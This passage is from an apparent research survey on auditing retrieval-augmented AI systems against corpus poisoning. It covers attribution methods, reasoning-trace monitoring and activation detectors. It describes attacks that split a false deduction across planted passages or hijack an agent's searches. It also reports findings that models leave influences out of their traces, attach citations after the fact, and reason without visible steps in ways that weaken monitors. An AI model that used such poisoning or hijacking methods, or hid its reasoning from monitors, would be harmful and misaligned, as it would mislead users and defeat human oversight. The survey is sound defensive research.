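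Yuan and colleagues distinguish three questions about a fact that appears in more than one place. Removing one copy tests whether the answer needs that copy, and removing every copy tests whether the answer depends on the fact at all. If each copy would have been enough on its own, no combination of removals can show which one the model read. An auditor who is checking premises usually needs to know only whether the answer depends on the fact, because a false claim is false in every copy.

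To remove all the copies, an auditor has to find them. Yuan and colleagues tried an automatic method in which a model states the fact that a passage contains, searches for other text that might contain it, and checks each candidate before covering it. For three of the models, this closed 78 percent of the gap between covering one location and covering all the known ones. However, the search found only about half of the pages that held a copy, and with GPT-6.1 Sol, 69 percent of correct answers survived the covering.

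Repeated runs of the same prompt can also disagree; GPT-6.1 Sol switched between right and wrong on 3 percent of the comparison questions. A pairwise interaction combines four runs. If each run had an independent 3 percent chance of such an error, about 11 percent of the interactions would include at least one error.

Planted passages that support each other cause the same problem as honest copies. *Consistency Is the Attack Surface* (2026) reports an experiment that varied the number of coordinated planted passages while keeping the question and the clean evidence fixed. The attack success rate was 6.4 percent with none, 48.4 percent with one, 54.3 percent with two and 57.8 percent with three. Going from three planted passages to two therefore lowers the rate by only 3.5 points, while removing all three lowers it by about 51.

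Some methods deliberately give repeated evidence less credit. *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) introduces RISE, which scores each part of the prompt only for what the rest can't supply. This helps find irreplaceable evidence, but two copies of a planted claim might both score close to zero, and an auditor would want to see at least one.

### Removing passages at random

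ContextCite removes many parts of the prompt at once. It picks random subsets of the sources, usually sentences, and measures how likely the model is to write its original answer from each subset. It then fits a linear model that predicts this likelihood (on a logit scale, log(*p*/(1 − *p*))) by adding the weights of the sources present. Each source's weight is its attribution score. ContextCite fits the weights with the lasso, which pushes most of them to zero, because a statement usually depends on only a few sources.

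Cohen-Wang and colleagues compared ContextCite with leave-one-out, attention weights and other methods on three datasets, including HotpotQA. With 32 runs, ContextCite matched or beat all the other methods at predicting how removals would change the answer. In one example, 32 runs were enough for a text of 98 sentences, where leave-one-out would have needed 98 removals.

An auditor can find a planted pair with a linear model, even though the model has no interaction term. Suppose the auditor fits a simple sum of weights to the World Cup values, with every subset equally likely and without the logit scale or the lasso. A and B then get a weight of 1/2 each. Both would rank at the top, although the model would wrongly predict that each has some effect alone. The weights shrink as a deduction gets longer, to 1/4 each for three necessary passages and 1/8 each for four, so longer chains would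 be harder to tell from noise.

Adding a copy of A lowers A's weight to 1/4, which is still better than the zero that leave-one-out gives it. Yuan and colleagues observed this kind of splitting when they ran ContextCite on their documents. Text marked as evidence scored about a third as high with a copy present as without one, and its average rank fell from 2.7 to 13.0.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues also tested ContextCite on prompt injection, in which a document contains instructions to the model. The injected text had the highest score in more than 95 percent of cases. They suggest having a person inspect the top-scoring sources. However, an injected instruction usually controls the answer by itself, so this test is easier than finding a falsehood split across passages.

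Other researchers have reduced the computation that leave-one-out requires. *AttriBoT* (2024) includes a version that runs the removals on a smaller stand-in model, with some loss of accuracy. In *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026) estimate the score of every token in a prompt. The number of runs they need depends on the accuracy required, not on the prompt's length, and they prove that no method with the same kind of access can do substantially better. Their guarantee assumes stability, meaning that as the prompt's tokens are gradually muted, the higher-order terms in the model's response shrink quickly. Their method also needs gradients, which a deployer renting a closed model doesn't have. Neither method helps when evidence is duplicated, because the exact leave-one-out score that both approximate is already zero.

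### Finding groups among many sentences

An auditor with ten passages can afford to test every pair. Splitting the passages into sentences would locate the evidence more precisely, but a hundred sentences form 4,950 pairs and about 10³⁰ subsets. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, make the search manageable by assuming that only a few groups of sentences matter. They write *v* as a sum with one term for every possible group *T*:

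*v*(*S*) = Σ *F*(*T*) × (−1)^(number of items that *S* and *T* share)

The numbers *F*(*T*) are called Fourier coefficients, and a prompt with ten passages has 1,024 of them. If the answer Argentina depends only on A and B, all but four are zero: *F*(none) and *F*(AB) are 1/4, and *F*(A) and *F*(B) are −1/4. The four terms add up to 1 when both passages are present and to 0 when either is missing.

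SPEX finds the large coefficients without calculating the rest. It masks sentences in patterns taken from an error-correcting code, which engineers use to recover messages sent over a noisy channel. Each pattern mixes many coefficients, but if few are large, most mixtures contain at most one large coefficient. The way the result changes between related patterns then identifies the group that coefficient belongs to. For 100 inputs and groups of up to five, this takes about 20,000 runs. Kang and colleagues warn that SPEX can fail if many groups matter.

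The researchers tested SPEX on HotpotQA, where people had already labelled the sentences needed to answer each question. They used Llama-3.2-3B and treated each sentence as an input. For each question, they scored the ten strongest interactions by the share of sentences that were labelled, so an interaction among three sentences, two of them labelled, would score 2/3. SPEX had a higher average score than two methods that test every group of up to three sentences, regardless of the number of runs. In one example with 128 sentences, which was too long for the other two methods to run on, the strongest three-way interaction SPEX found consisted of exactly the three labelled sentences.

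This is encouraging, but the labels mark the sentences a reader needs, which may differ from those the model used. A model that learned one of the facts in training could answer without using the sentence that states it. The results of an accurate attribution method would then not match the labels.

Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, cut the computation needed by about nine-tenths. They noticed that when a large group matters, the smaller groups inside it usually matter too, as A and B do in the example above. On two other tasks, classifying film reviews and matching images to captions, they took the most important groups and removed one member at a time. More than 80 percent of the resulting smaller groups were also among the most important.

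Decision trees are good at learning this nested structure. ProxySPEX runs the language model on random subsets and trains a series of small trees to predict its output, with each tree correcting the errors of the earlier ones. It then calculates the Fourier coefficients from the trees without running the language model again.

On HotpotQA questions with 64 to 128 sentences, Butler and colleagues compared ProxySPEX with a lasso like ContextCite's, using Llama-3.1-8B. ProxySPEX predicted the effect of new random removals better, and the gap widened as both methods were given more model runs. Across all four datasets, the improvement was roughly 15 to 25 percent. Removing the sentences ProxySPEX chose also changed the output more than removing those the lasso chose. The original SPEX didn't beat the lasso on this second test, because it would have needed more runs than they allowed.

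The more efficient method still used between 2*n* log₂ *n* and 8*n* log₂ *n* runs for *n* sentences. Explaining one answer based on a hundred sentences would take about 1,300 to 5,300 runs, which might be acceptable after a serious error but not for routine questions. A deployer who works with ten whole passages doesn't need SPEX, since trying all 1,024 subsets would take fewer runs and testing every pair takes 56.

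### Filtering by influence

Kumar, Nielson and colleagues (2026), in *RAGuard*, use leave-one-out to remove suspicious passages automatically. Their filter, the Zero-Knowledge Inference Patch (ZKIP), has the model answer once from all five retrieved passages and once more with each passage missing. It gives each passage the score

*A*(*i*) = (1 − *s*(*i*)) + 0.5 × max(0, Δ*H*(*i*))

where *s* is the similarity between the original answer and the answer without the passage, and Δ*H* is how much the model's uncertainty falls when the passage is gone. If the similarity is 0.4 and the uncertainty falls by 0.2, the score is 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.7. ZKIP discards the top-scoring passage before the final answer. It needs no examples of poison and no knowledge of the right answer. The cost is six runs per question, or eleven with ten passages.

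The main test used Natural Questions and poisoned documents that a language model made by rewriting true passages. With 10 percent of the documents poisoned, attacks succeeded 10.1 percent of the time with an ordinary retriever and 7.2 percent with one trained to rank poisoned documents lower. ZKIP reduced both rates to zero, and did so again with 30 percent poisoned.

These zeros are based on few attacks. At the 10 percent level, only 69 questions had a planted passage among the retrieved candidates, and ZKIP stopped seven successful attacks with one retriever and five with the other. Kumar and colleagues ran each condition once and didn't test PoisonedRAG. They report how well retrieval held up but not how often the final answers were correct, which leaves unclear how much useful evidence the filter removed.

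The researchers argue that ZKIP differs from ordinary attribution because it looks for passages whose removal makes the model steadier, which should be true of poisoned passages but not of good evidence. Only the second term of the score measures whether the model becomes steadier. The first term rises whenever the answer changes, whether it improves or gets worse. The researchers planned an experiment to separate the two terms but had not finished it.

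The first term is a problem for multi-hop questions. In an untampered prompt about Ryu Hye-young's series, removing the passage with the episode count would change the answer from 20 to "don't know", so the passage would get a high score. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that ZKIP's signals weaken on multi-hop tasks, because removing context is expected to change the answers even when nobody has planted anything.

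They also call single removal "structurally blind" to several planted passages that assert the same falsehood. One remedy they propose is to repeat the test after each removal, but they haven't measured how well this works.

That weakness concerns copied passages, and the two InceptionRAG passages aren't copies of each other. Removing either one breaks the deduction, so both should score high, and ZKIP has to discard only one of them. It might therefore work well against Zhang and colleagues' attack, although nobody has tested this. It would also damage honest two-hop answers, because they too need both of their passages.

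### Honest pairs interact too

The television question has the same interaction as the World Cup question if the model has to rely on the passages.

| Passages in the prompt | Does it answer Argentina? | Does it answer 20 episodes? |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| First only (2016 Olympics / the actress's role) | 0 | 0 |
| Second only (same team won both / length of *Reply 1988*) | 0 | 0 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |
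| Interaction | 1 | 1 |

These numbers do not show that one pair is false. *Verification Without Sufficiency* (2026) suggests how strongly genuine evidence can interact. An entailment model judged whether the evidence for multi-hop questions implied the right answer. It assigned an average probability of 0.103 given one of the needed passages and 0.560 given two. Putting these averages into the formula gives an interaction of at least 0.560 − 0.103 − 0.103, or about 0.35. However, this measures what the text implies, and a model may not need all of the text to answer.

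An experiment in *CUE-R* (2026) withheld evidence from the answering model, Qwen-3 8B, on 51 HotpotQA questions for which the system had retrieved at least two needed passages. Removing the first passage lowered the F1 score by 0.205 on average, removing the second lowered it by 0.186, and removing both lowered it by 0.493. For 13.7 percent of the questions, the answer survived either removal alone but not both together.

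The average interaction is 0.205 + 0.186 − 0.493, or about −0.10, which suggests that the passages overlapped slightly. *CUE-R* instead presents this result as evidence that the passages are jointly necessary. An answer that survives the removal of either passage, but not the removal of both, behaves as if the two passages were copies. The model may have remembered some of the Wikipedia facts, or other passages in the prompt may have supplied the missing information.

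Honest and planted pairs may still differ. A model can often supply a missing true fact from its training, but it is unlikely to supply a planted false one, such as Argentina winning the 2016 Olympics. A strong positive interaction might therefore weakly suggest poisoning when the subject is well known. With private or recent documents, honest pairs would interact just as strongly.

Other ways of measuring influence have the same limitation. TRACE, a detector described in *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (2026), looks for influential words that recur across the retrieved documents. According to the paper, TRACE can't determine whether the agreement it finds is true or false, or benign or malicious. Cordon-MAS combines its influence score with a check for support in other documents, so influence alone isn't enough to reject a claim.

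Attribution is more useful for choosing which premises to check, as long as they are checked against something outside the selected passages. Cohen-Wang and colleagues gave a model only ContextCite's top sources and asked whether its earlier answer was correct. On HotpotQA and Natural Questions, this separated right answers from wrong ones much better than showing the model the whole context. With InceptionRAG, however, the top sources would probably be the two planted passages. A model that saw only those would have good reason to confirm Argentina, because the selection would have removed the passages that name France.

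## Reading the model's written reasoning and internal activity

Reading a reasoning trace takes much less computation than rerunning the system with each passage removed in turn, because the model has already written the trace. The trace may also show explicitly which passages the model relied on. This helps an auditor only if the trace is faithful to how the model reached its answer, and experiments have found many cases where it isn't. Some defenders therefore ignore the text and train detectors on the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes a prompt.

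### What a trace monitor can flag

A trace monitor is usually a second language model that checks the question, retrieved passages, trace and answer for a list of warning signs and reports any it finds. Unlike a step checker, which scores each inference separately, a monitor can also use the doubts, abandoned ideas and remarks about sources in the trace.

One warning sign is an unsupported step, such as moving from Bo-ra to *Reply 1988* when no passage connects the two. Another is heavy reliance on one odd source. In the World Cup example, a complete trace would show the model using a passage about the Olympics to answer a question about a famous football final. A monitor can also catch a contradiction that the model mentions and then ignores. If the model writes that one passage names France but still answers Argentina, the system has good reason to withhold the answer. Ordinary code should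 withhold it, because in the Cordon-MAS tests a model told to look for contradictions still endorsed some planted claims.

Legitimate multi-hop questions, such as the one about *Reply 1988*, would also trigger the odd-source warning, because a passage needed to answer them may look just as out of place.

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports that monitoring reasoning traces (also called chains of thought) can be far more effective than monitoring only a model's actions and outputs. That work looks for misbehaviour by the model itself. In corpus poisoning, the attacker has misled the model, which isn't trying to hide anything, so its trace may reflect its reasoning more accurately. But a monitor that reads the same planted passages might accept them too.

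Traces also differ in how much of the reasoning they contain. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes measuring legibility (whether a person can follow the trace) and coverage (whether it contains all the reasoning needed to produce the answer), but neither measure tests faithfulness. A trace that says only "the passages show that Argentina won" is legible but has poor coverage.

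A provider may hide a closed model's trace, which is why *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) left such models out of its experiments. If the provider releases a summary instead, the summary might keep the main steps but drop a brief remark that one passage named France. The deployer then can't tell whether the model missed the contradiction or the summary left it out.

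### Traces that omit an influence

*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* inserted extra reasoning into the traces of open models. The insertions reliably changed the answers, so the trace does affect what a model writes next. When asked about the change, the models rarely mentioned the inserted reasoning. Qwen3-235B acknowledged it in only 17.9 percent of cases when the insertion was extreme. Models acknowledged plausible insertions more often, but most still did so infrequently. An auditor should therefore read the original trace and not rely on the model's later explanation.

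*Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues Are Delivered* (2026) tested 15 open-weight models in a setting closer to RAG. The models received cues that hinted at a preference, either in the user's message or in text that a tool returned, and the study checked whether the trace mentioned a cue that had shaped the answer. All 15 models more often followed a cue without mentioning it when the cue came through a tool. This also happened more often with implicit cues than with explicit ones in 28 of 30 comparisons.

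An agentic RAG system receives passages as search tool output, so these results suggest that a trace is least informative about the material an attacker can plant. However, the results concern preferences rather than factual premises, and the tasks may not have needed several steps of reasoning, so the models could leave their reasoning out of the trace. A hard multi-hop question might require them to write out more of it. More reasoning effort reduced silent adoption in every test of the GPT-OSS models but not consistently in the others.

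Commercial pressure to shorten traces may make this worse, though perhaps not by much. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) applied three methods of training for shorter reasoning to three small open models. Faithfulness mostly fell, but the traces largely kept their monitorability, or usefulness to a monitor. Where monitorability fell, the loss depended on how much shorter training had made the trace relative to the original model's, not on the trace's absolute length. Developers can also train for monitorability directly. In *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026), this substantially restored monitorability in models the researchers had deliberately made harder to monitor. With ordinary models, it improved predictions of safety behaviour on three benchmarks, but predicting safety behaviour is a different task from spotting a false premise.

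A more radical option is to make the trace produce the answer. *Structural Chain-of-Thought* (Senatorov, Vafin and colleagues, 2026) trains models to write a graph of operations, which ordinary software then executes. The paper reports better accuracy than supervised training on graphs alone, across five benchmarks and four model families, and outputs up to five or six times shorter than those from more usual training methods. Its tests suggest that the trained models tend to derive answers from the graph, although a model could still settle on an answer first and write a graph to match. For the World Cup question, the graph would take the two planted claims as inputs and return Argentina. The answer would still be wrong, but the auditor would know which two premises to check.

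### Citations attached after the answer

RAG systems often cite a passage for each sentence, but these citations may not be a reliable substitute for a trace, because a model can cite a passage it didn't use. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) distinguish correct citations, which support the statement, from faithful ones, which the model actually relied on to produce it. They use the term post-rationalisation for cases where a model answers from what it learned in training and then attaches a passage that agrees. In their experiment, up to 57 percent of citations were unfaithful.

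In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) repeated the experiment with an added control. Their models answered from five passages and cited one passage per sentence. The researchers then copied four consecutive words from a sentence of the answer into a passage the model had not cited for that sentence, and ran the question again. The original source stayed in the prompt, so a model that chose citations by meaning should have kept its original citation.

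In one case, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. When four words of that answer were added to the plot summary of a Batman television episode, the model gave the same answer but cited the episode.

With Qwen2.5-7B, the citation moved to the altered passage for 14.0 percent of sentences on NQ, 9.1 percent on QAMPARI, 14.8 percent on HAGRID and 2.9 percent on RAGTruth. The first three datasets use Wikipedia and the last uses web documents. Three search agents that other teams had trained from the same model by rewarding correct answers did no better. The samples were large enough to detect a change of about seven percentage points, so this training probably doesn't have a large effect on citations, though it might have a small one.

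Without the control, a test like this can easily mislead. In one variant, the researchers planted the words in a passage that the answer already cited for another sentence. Every original answer therefore cited the passage, while between 79 and 90 percent of the new answers cited it somewhere, so planting the words had made the citation less common. Taken alone, the rate for the new answers would look like severe post-rationalisation.

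A citation that moves shows that the model chooses sources partly by matching words. It doesn't prove that the first citation was unfaithful, because the model may have taken the answer from the Ledger article and then picked a citation by a separate, cruder process. *Cited but Unused* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) describes a study by van Dort and Heuss that found something like this inside one 8-billion-parameter model, where shallow rules for choosing citations ran in parallel with answering. An auditor who checks only the cited passages could therefore miss the planted passage that the answer came from.

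Abbas and colleagues measured how often an answer comes from the model's memory instead of the retrieved passages. They replaced a value in the answer, typically a date, with a false one everywhere it appeared in the passages, then asked the question again. A model that repeated the original value must have remembered it. Among the claims the test could classify, 1.2 percent came from memory with the smallest Qwen2.5 model, 13.3 percent with the largest and 15.7 percent with Llama-3.1-8B. With Qwen2.5-7B, the rate rose from 4.6 percent when they changed the date by two to five years to 16.3 percent when they changed it by more than a century. In the four larger models, 89 to 100 percent of remembered claims carried a citation, about the same as for claims from the passages.

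These remembered claims have misleading citations, but they are less worrying for a defender against poisoning because the model did not adopt the false value from the altered passages. Most of the classified answers did repeat that value.

In about a quarter of its records, the largest Qwen model reported the value in the passages, gave the value it remembered and objected that the source seemed wrong. The other five models did this in less than 1 percent of their records. A trace monitor could easily detect such an objection, which is a good reason to let a model write more than a bare answer.

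The usual way to verify a citation is with an entailment model, but in this experiment that method did no better than chance at separating claims the language model remembered from claims it based on the passages. Abbas and colleagues call the failure structural, because a model that answers from memory picks a passage that agrees with its memory. That argument works for ordinary documents, where passage and memory often agree, but it doesn't explain these results. With Qwen2.5-7B, none of the 35 remembered claims appeared in the passage cited for it, and a careful reader could have seen the mismatch. The entailment models apparently missed changed values. If so, they would also be unreliable at catching false numbers in an audit.

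Of ten other methods, the best ones compared the model's probabilities at the disputed word with and without the passages, and reached an average AUC of about 0.79. Leaving out one passage at a time gave only 0.54 to 0.67. Even the better methods show what the model already knew, which may differ from what it used, and Abbas and colleagues judge them too inaccurate to act on.

### Reasoning without visible steps

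A trace may also be short because the model did most of its reasoning without writing it down. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examines how well a model reasons without a written trace and how well it can control what a trace contains. Reasoning without a trace improves as the base model gets better at predicting text and with some changes in architecture. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase control over the trace. OpenAI calls these two abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability but concludes that both suggest a trend towards more intelligent models that are harder to monitor through their traces.

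Released models already show signs of this. OpenAI reports in the system card for GPT-6 Astra that the model is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol. The UK AI Security Institute likewise concludes in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) urges every frontier laboratory to publish how its models' unwritten reasoning changes as their text prediction improves. That would help deployers judge how much to infer from a missing step in a trace.

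Combining two retrieved facts takes very little reasoning, so a model that can solve hard problems without writing anything can probably make InceptionRAG's deduction without writing it down. It might write only that the passages support Argentina, which gives the monitor no odd source or dropped contradiction to find. Zhang and colleagues describe the model as combining evidence through implicit reasoning. Their experiments don't show how often it did this silently, because the 100 tokens they allowed were enough to write out the deduction in three short lines.

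Suppose the trace shows the deduction in a share *c* of poisoned answers, and the monitor flags a share *d* of those traces. It then catches

*c* × *d*

of the attacks by reading the deduction. If half the traces show it and the monitor flags 90 percent of them, it catches 45 percent. Even a perfect monitor would catch only half.

A deployer could instead require the model to list its premises and steps, and withhold any answer that doesn't follow from them. The model might write the steps after reaching the answer, but the auditor can still check them and verify the premises. The auditor could then remove the passages listed as premises to test whether the answer depends on them.

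Another option is to use a smaller model. Инк, a Russian business publication, reports that in earlier OpenAI research a fairly small model with a long trace sometimes matched a more powerful model with a short one. The small model was easier to monitor but needed more computation, which a company that answers millions of questions might not accept.

### Detecting poison from activations

AVFilter uses one internal signal, the attention from the answer to each passage. *RevPRAG* (Tan, Luan and colleagues, 2024) uses much more of the model's internal state. Its detector reads the activations of the prompt's last token in every layer, just before the model begins its answer. By then the model has processed the question and all the passages together, so the activations might reflect a combination of passages that is missing from the trace.

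To train the detector, the researchers ran poisoning attacks and collected examples in which the system retrieved accurate passages and answered correctly, and others in which it retrieved planted passages and gave the attacker's answer. A neural network of a type common in image recognition learns to place examples of the same kind close together and examples of different kinds far apart. For a new question, the detector finds the closest of 100 labelled examples and assigns the same label, which takes about two milliseconds.

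The tests covered five open models, from GPT2-XL to Llama2-13B, on NQ, HotpotQA and MS-MARCO. RevPRAG caught 97.0 to 99.9 percent of poisoned answers and wrongly flagged 0.1 to 7.0 percent of correct ones. For every model, false alarms were most common on HotpotQA, the multi-hop dataset.

Tan and colleagues also tested Chain-of-Scrutiny, a defence that has the model write out its reasoning and checks whether the reasoning is consistent with the answer. The table gives results with Llama3-8B. Each cell shows the percentage of poisoned answers caught, followed by the percentage of correct answers wrongly flagged.

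| Dataset | Chain-of-Scrutiny | RevPRAG |
|---|---|---|
| NQ | 48.8 / 14.6 | 98.6 / 0.9 |
| HotpotQA | 19.4 / 25.0 | 97.3 / 1.7 |
| MS-MARCO | 77.1 / 2.7 | 97.8 / 1.1 |

On HotpotQA, Chain-of-Scrutiny flagged correct answers more often than poisoned ones. This makes sense if the model reasons consistently from the planted passages. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the method was designed for backdoors, which are hidden triggers that an attacker builds into the model itself. A stronger model than Llama3-8B would probably write and check reasoning better. Still, the result suggests that checking a trace for consistency does little to catch false premises.

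RevPRAG's results may not carry over to poisoned content that is split across passages. RevPRAG tests three attacks, PoisonedRAG, GARAG and PRCAP, and none of them divides a deduction between documents. Detection rates stayed high whether the attacker planted one passage or five, but the extra PoisonedRAG passages repeat the false answer rather than split it up.

It is also unclear what the detector responds to. The poisoned training examples contain unusual text, conflict with facts the model may have learned in training, and lead to a wrong answer, while the clean examples do none of these. If the detector responds to a conflict between the answer and what the model learned, it might flag the answer "Argentina" in the World Cup example. If it responds to a passage that states the false answer, it would probably miss the attack, because neither InceptionRAG passage states it. Errors not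 caused by an attack, such as a wrong answer from an accurate passage, belong to neither training class. Tan and colleagues suggest collecting new training data as new attacks appear, but a defender can do this only after learning of the attack.

*Defending RAG Against Knowledge Poisoning Using Cross-Encoder Activation Signals* (Moradi, Noughabi and colleagues, 2026) presents CEG-RAG, which uses activations from the reranker that sorts the passages before the generator reads them. The reranker is a cross-encoder, meaning that it reads the question together with one passage and estimates how relevant the passage is. CEG-RAG uses the activations from these readings to judge whether any retrieved passages are poisoned and, if so, which ones.

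It learns to do both through multi-instance learning, a method for training on groups of items. A group of ten passages might be labeled only as containing poison, and the detector has to identify which passages distinguish it from clean groups. When CEG-RAG detects poison, it replaces the riskiest passages before the generator answers, so the prompt stays within the same size limit.

Moradi and colleagues tested CEG-RAG against a poisoning attack on the same three datasets. CEG-RAG detected more than 85 percent of poisoned sets and located more than 88.4 percent of the planted material, with very few false alarms. Attack success fell by an average of 88.74 percent.

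Both detectors predate InceptionRAG, so neither paper tests its detector against that attack. CEG-RAG is at a particular disadvantage because its reranker reads one passage at a time and never processes both halves of the deduction together. The reranker's activations therefore can't reflect the deduction, but they could still reflect other oddities in the planted passages, such as the repeated question and the authoritative-sounding labels.

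### Checking the computation behind a step

Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, use a model's internals to judge one reasoning step at a time. Their method, Circuit-based Reasoning Verification (CRV), has four stages:

1. The researchers replace certain processing layers of the model with transcoders, components that imitate those layers using features a person can often interpret. One feature, for example, might respond to multiplication.
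2. For each step, they trace influence backwards from the model's output through these features to the words in the prompt. This produces an attribution graph.
3. They reduce the graph to a list of measurements, such as the number of active features and how densely they connect.
4. A classifier learns from labelled steps which measurements go with errors.

CRV was tested with Llama 3.1 8B on Boolean expressions, arithmetic, and GSM8K, a set of school math problems. The last column shows how many correct steps CRV would flag as errors at a threshold that catches 95 percent of errors.

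| Task | AUC, CRV | AUC, best other method | Correct steps flagged by CRV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean expressions | 0.76 | 0.59 | 79 percent |
| Arithmetic | 0.92 | 0.76 | 37 percent |
| GSM8K | 0.70 | 0.63 | 80 percent |

CRV beat every method it was compared with, including simple classifiers trained on the activations. But using it to catch nearly all errors on GSM8K would mean rejecting four out of five correct steps.

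The patterns that reveal errors also differ between tasks. A classifier trained only on arithmetic reached an AUC of 0.57 on GSM8K, worse than the best other method, while one trained on all three tasks reached 0.71. None of the three tasks involves retrieved documents, so a RAG auditor would probably need many labelled steps from retrieval questions.

The graph can sometimes show why a step went wrong. When evaluating 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7), the model computed 5 + 9 = 14 and then multiplied by 7 too early. Zhao and colleagues found an unusually active feature associated with multiplication. When they set that feature to zero and reran the model from that point, the model added the remaining 7 before multiplying and reached the correct answer, 147.

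A classifier of this kind would probably fail against InceptionRAG, as a step checker does, because the error is in the premises and not in the computation. The attribution graph could be more useful than the classifier's verdict, because it traces influence back to words in the prompt. If most of the influence behind "Argentina" came from the two planted passages, an auditor would know which claims to check even if the trace were empty. Nobody has shown that this works with ten long passages, and Zhao and colleagues say CRV already takes too much computation for routine use.

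### What access each method needs

| Method | What the auditor needs | Who can usually use it |
|---|---|---|
| Trace monitoring | The full trace, not a summary | The provider, or a deployer with an open-weight model |
| Planting words or changing values in passages | Permission to edit the prompt and run the question again | Any deployer, even with a rented model |
| Comparing probabilities with and without passages | The model's probabilities for individual words | The provider, a deployer with an open-weight model, or a customer whose provider releases them |
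| RevPRAG | The generator's activations and examples of successful attacks | The provider, or a deployer with an open-weight model |
| CEG-RAG | The reranker's activations and examples of poisoned retrieval | A deployer that runs its own reranker |
| CRV | The model's weights, trained transcoders and labelled steps | The provider, or a well-equipped research team with an open-weight model |

CEG-RAG is the only one of the three activation methods that a deployer can use with a rented generator, because the reranker is a separate model. Tan and colleagues suggest that providers could run RevPRAG for their customers. The detector uses only the activations from each prompt, so a provider would not need to see a customer's whole collection, but would probably need training examples that resemble the customer's documents.

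## Auditing the search path of an agent

Even when a provider hides the reasoning trace, a deployer that runs the search tool can audit the agent's queries and the pages the search returns. This audit matters because a planted passage can change the agent's next query, and therefore what the model reads next.

Luo and colleagues treat this feedback from reading to planning as a separate security boundary. A planted page doesn't have to resemble the user's question, because it only needs to match one of the queries the agent writes. CaMeL protects the plan by fixing it before the model reads anything, but a research agent can't use this defense because it is useful only if it adjusts its plan to what it finds. More searching can dilute a planted page with accurate ones, but it increases the harm if that page steers the later searches.

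### Leading an agent away from the question

*KidnapRAG* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that uses three kinds of planted document. The first matches an early query and points the agent towards an unrelated search. The second keeps the agent on that search, where few genuine documents compete because the subject is invented. The third supplies the attacker's answer. In one example, the user asked whether two kinds of plant were both orchids. After reading the first planted document, the agent searched for a quotation by an invented person and never returned to orchids.

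The researchers tested the attack on two agent frameworks, ReAct and WebThinker, running each with two models on 100 questions from each of three multi-hop datasets. Across these 12 settings, the attack succeeded on 23 to 78 percent of questions, while PoisonedRAG, which was built for single-pass systems, never exceeded 10 percent. In three settings, all with the same model, a much simpler attack came within five percentage points of the tested attack, a gap that could be due to chance.

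The sequence matters as well as the content. When Choi and colleagues merged the three roles into one document, success on HotpotQA fell from 39 to 12 percent with Qwen2.5-32B and from 51 to 6 percent with QwQ-32B. With RAGDefender, a filter that removes passages that resemble one another, success fell to 10 percent with QwQ-32B but rose to 47 percent with Qwen2.5-32B.

In the main tests, the attacker could read the agent's intermediate steps, which some commercial products display. The attack's success rate in WebThinker ranged from 23 to 57 percent with access to these steps and from 23 to 38 percent without it. Hiding the steps therefore gives limited protection, and it also prevents outside auditors from reading them.

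These attacks may be easier to catch than one would expect from their success rates. The planted documents contain orders for the model, and the attacker wanted the same answer to every question, a harmful phrase in one test and a database command in another. Neither could answer a question about orchids, so a check that compares the answer with the question should reject both. Nobody tried this check, and the tests don't show how often the attack could produce a plausible wrong answer.

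### Measuring how far a trace has moved

Choi and colleagues used three measures to study what happens inside a hijacked run. One of them, **path divergence**, compares the run's trace with the trace of a run on the same question without planted documents. Software turns each step into an embedding, aligns the two sequences, and combines two distances, the difference in meaning between the steps and the difference in the direction the meaning moves from step to step.

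**Target redirection** measures whether the trace ends up closer to the attacker's answer:

redirection = (gain in similarity to the attacker's answer) − (gain in similarity to the right answer)

Each gain is the similarity at the last step minus the similarity at the first. If similarity to the attacker's answer rises from 0.1 to 0.5 while similarity to the right answer falls from 0.4 to 0.3, the gains are 0.4 and −0.1, so redirection is 0.4 − (−0.1) = 0.5.

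**Answer preference** follows the change during the run. After each step, the researchers score two possible next actions, giving the right answer and doing what the attacker wants:

preference = (average probability of the action's tokens) × e^(−average entropy)

Entropy here measures the model's uncertainty about each token. On HotpotQA, after an agent read the first planted document, its preference for the right answer fell or did not recover, and its preference for the attacker's action stayed high.

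Over 1,200 attacked questions, redirection averaged 0.31 when the attack succeeded and about zero when it failed. Divergence differed much less, averaging 0.40 for successful attacks and 0.34 for failed ones, and in WebThinker its correlation with success was only 0.10. A trace can apparently diverge a lot without ending at the attacker's answer. However, redirection may have a built-in advantage in distinguishing successful attacks, because the last step of a successful attack probably contains the attacker's answer.

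None of the three measures could detect an attack as it happens, because divergence requires a clean run of the same question and the other two require both the right answer and the attacker's.

OpenAI's moderation model flagged none of the hijacked ReAct traces and only 3 to 6 percent of those from QwQ-32B, but it flagged at least 92 percent of the ReAct traces from PoisonedRAG attacks with the same harmful target. Moderation models detect harmful content, and a search for an obscure quotation isn't harmful. A fairer test of whether an auditor can detect the hijacking would use a monitor that checks whether a question about orchids gives the agent any reason to run that search.

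### Changing the standard of comparison

Such a monitor would have more trouble with agenda seeding, an attack that Luo and colleagues designed, because the agent's searches stay on the subject. Suppose a user asks which portable power station to buy. The attacker's pages introduce an invented measure of quality and report that a mediocre product does well on it. They contain no instructions to the model and don't call the product the best overall. The agent reads about the measure, often searches for it, and may then rank the products by it.

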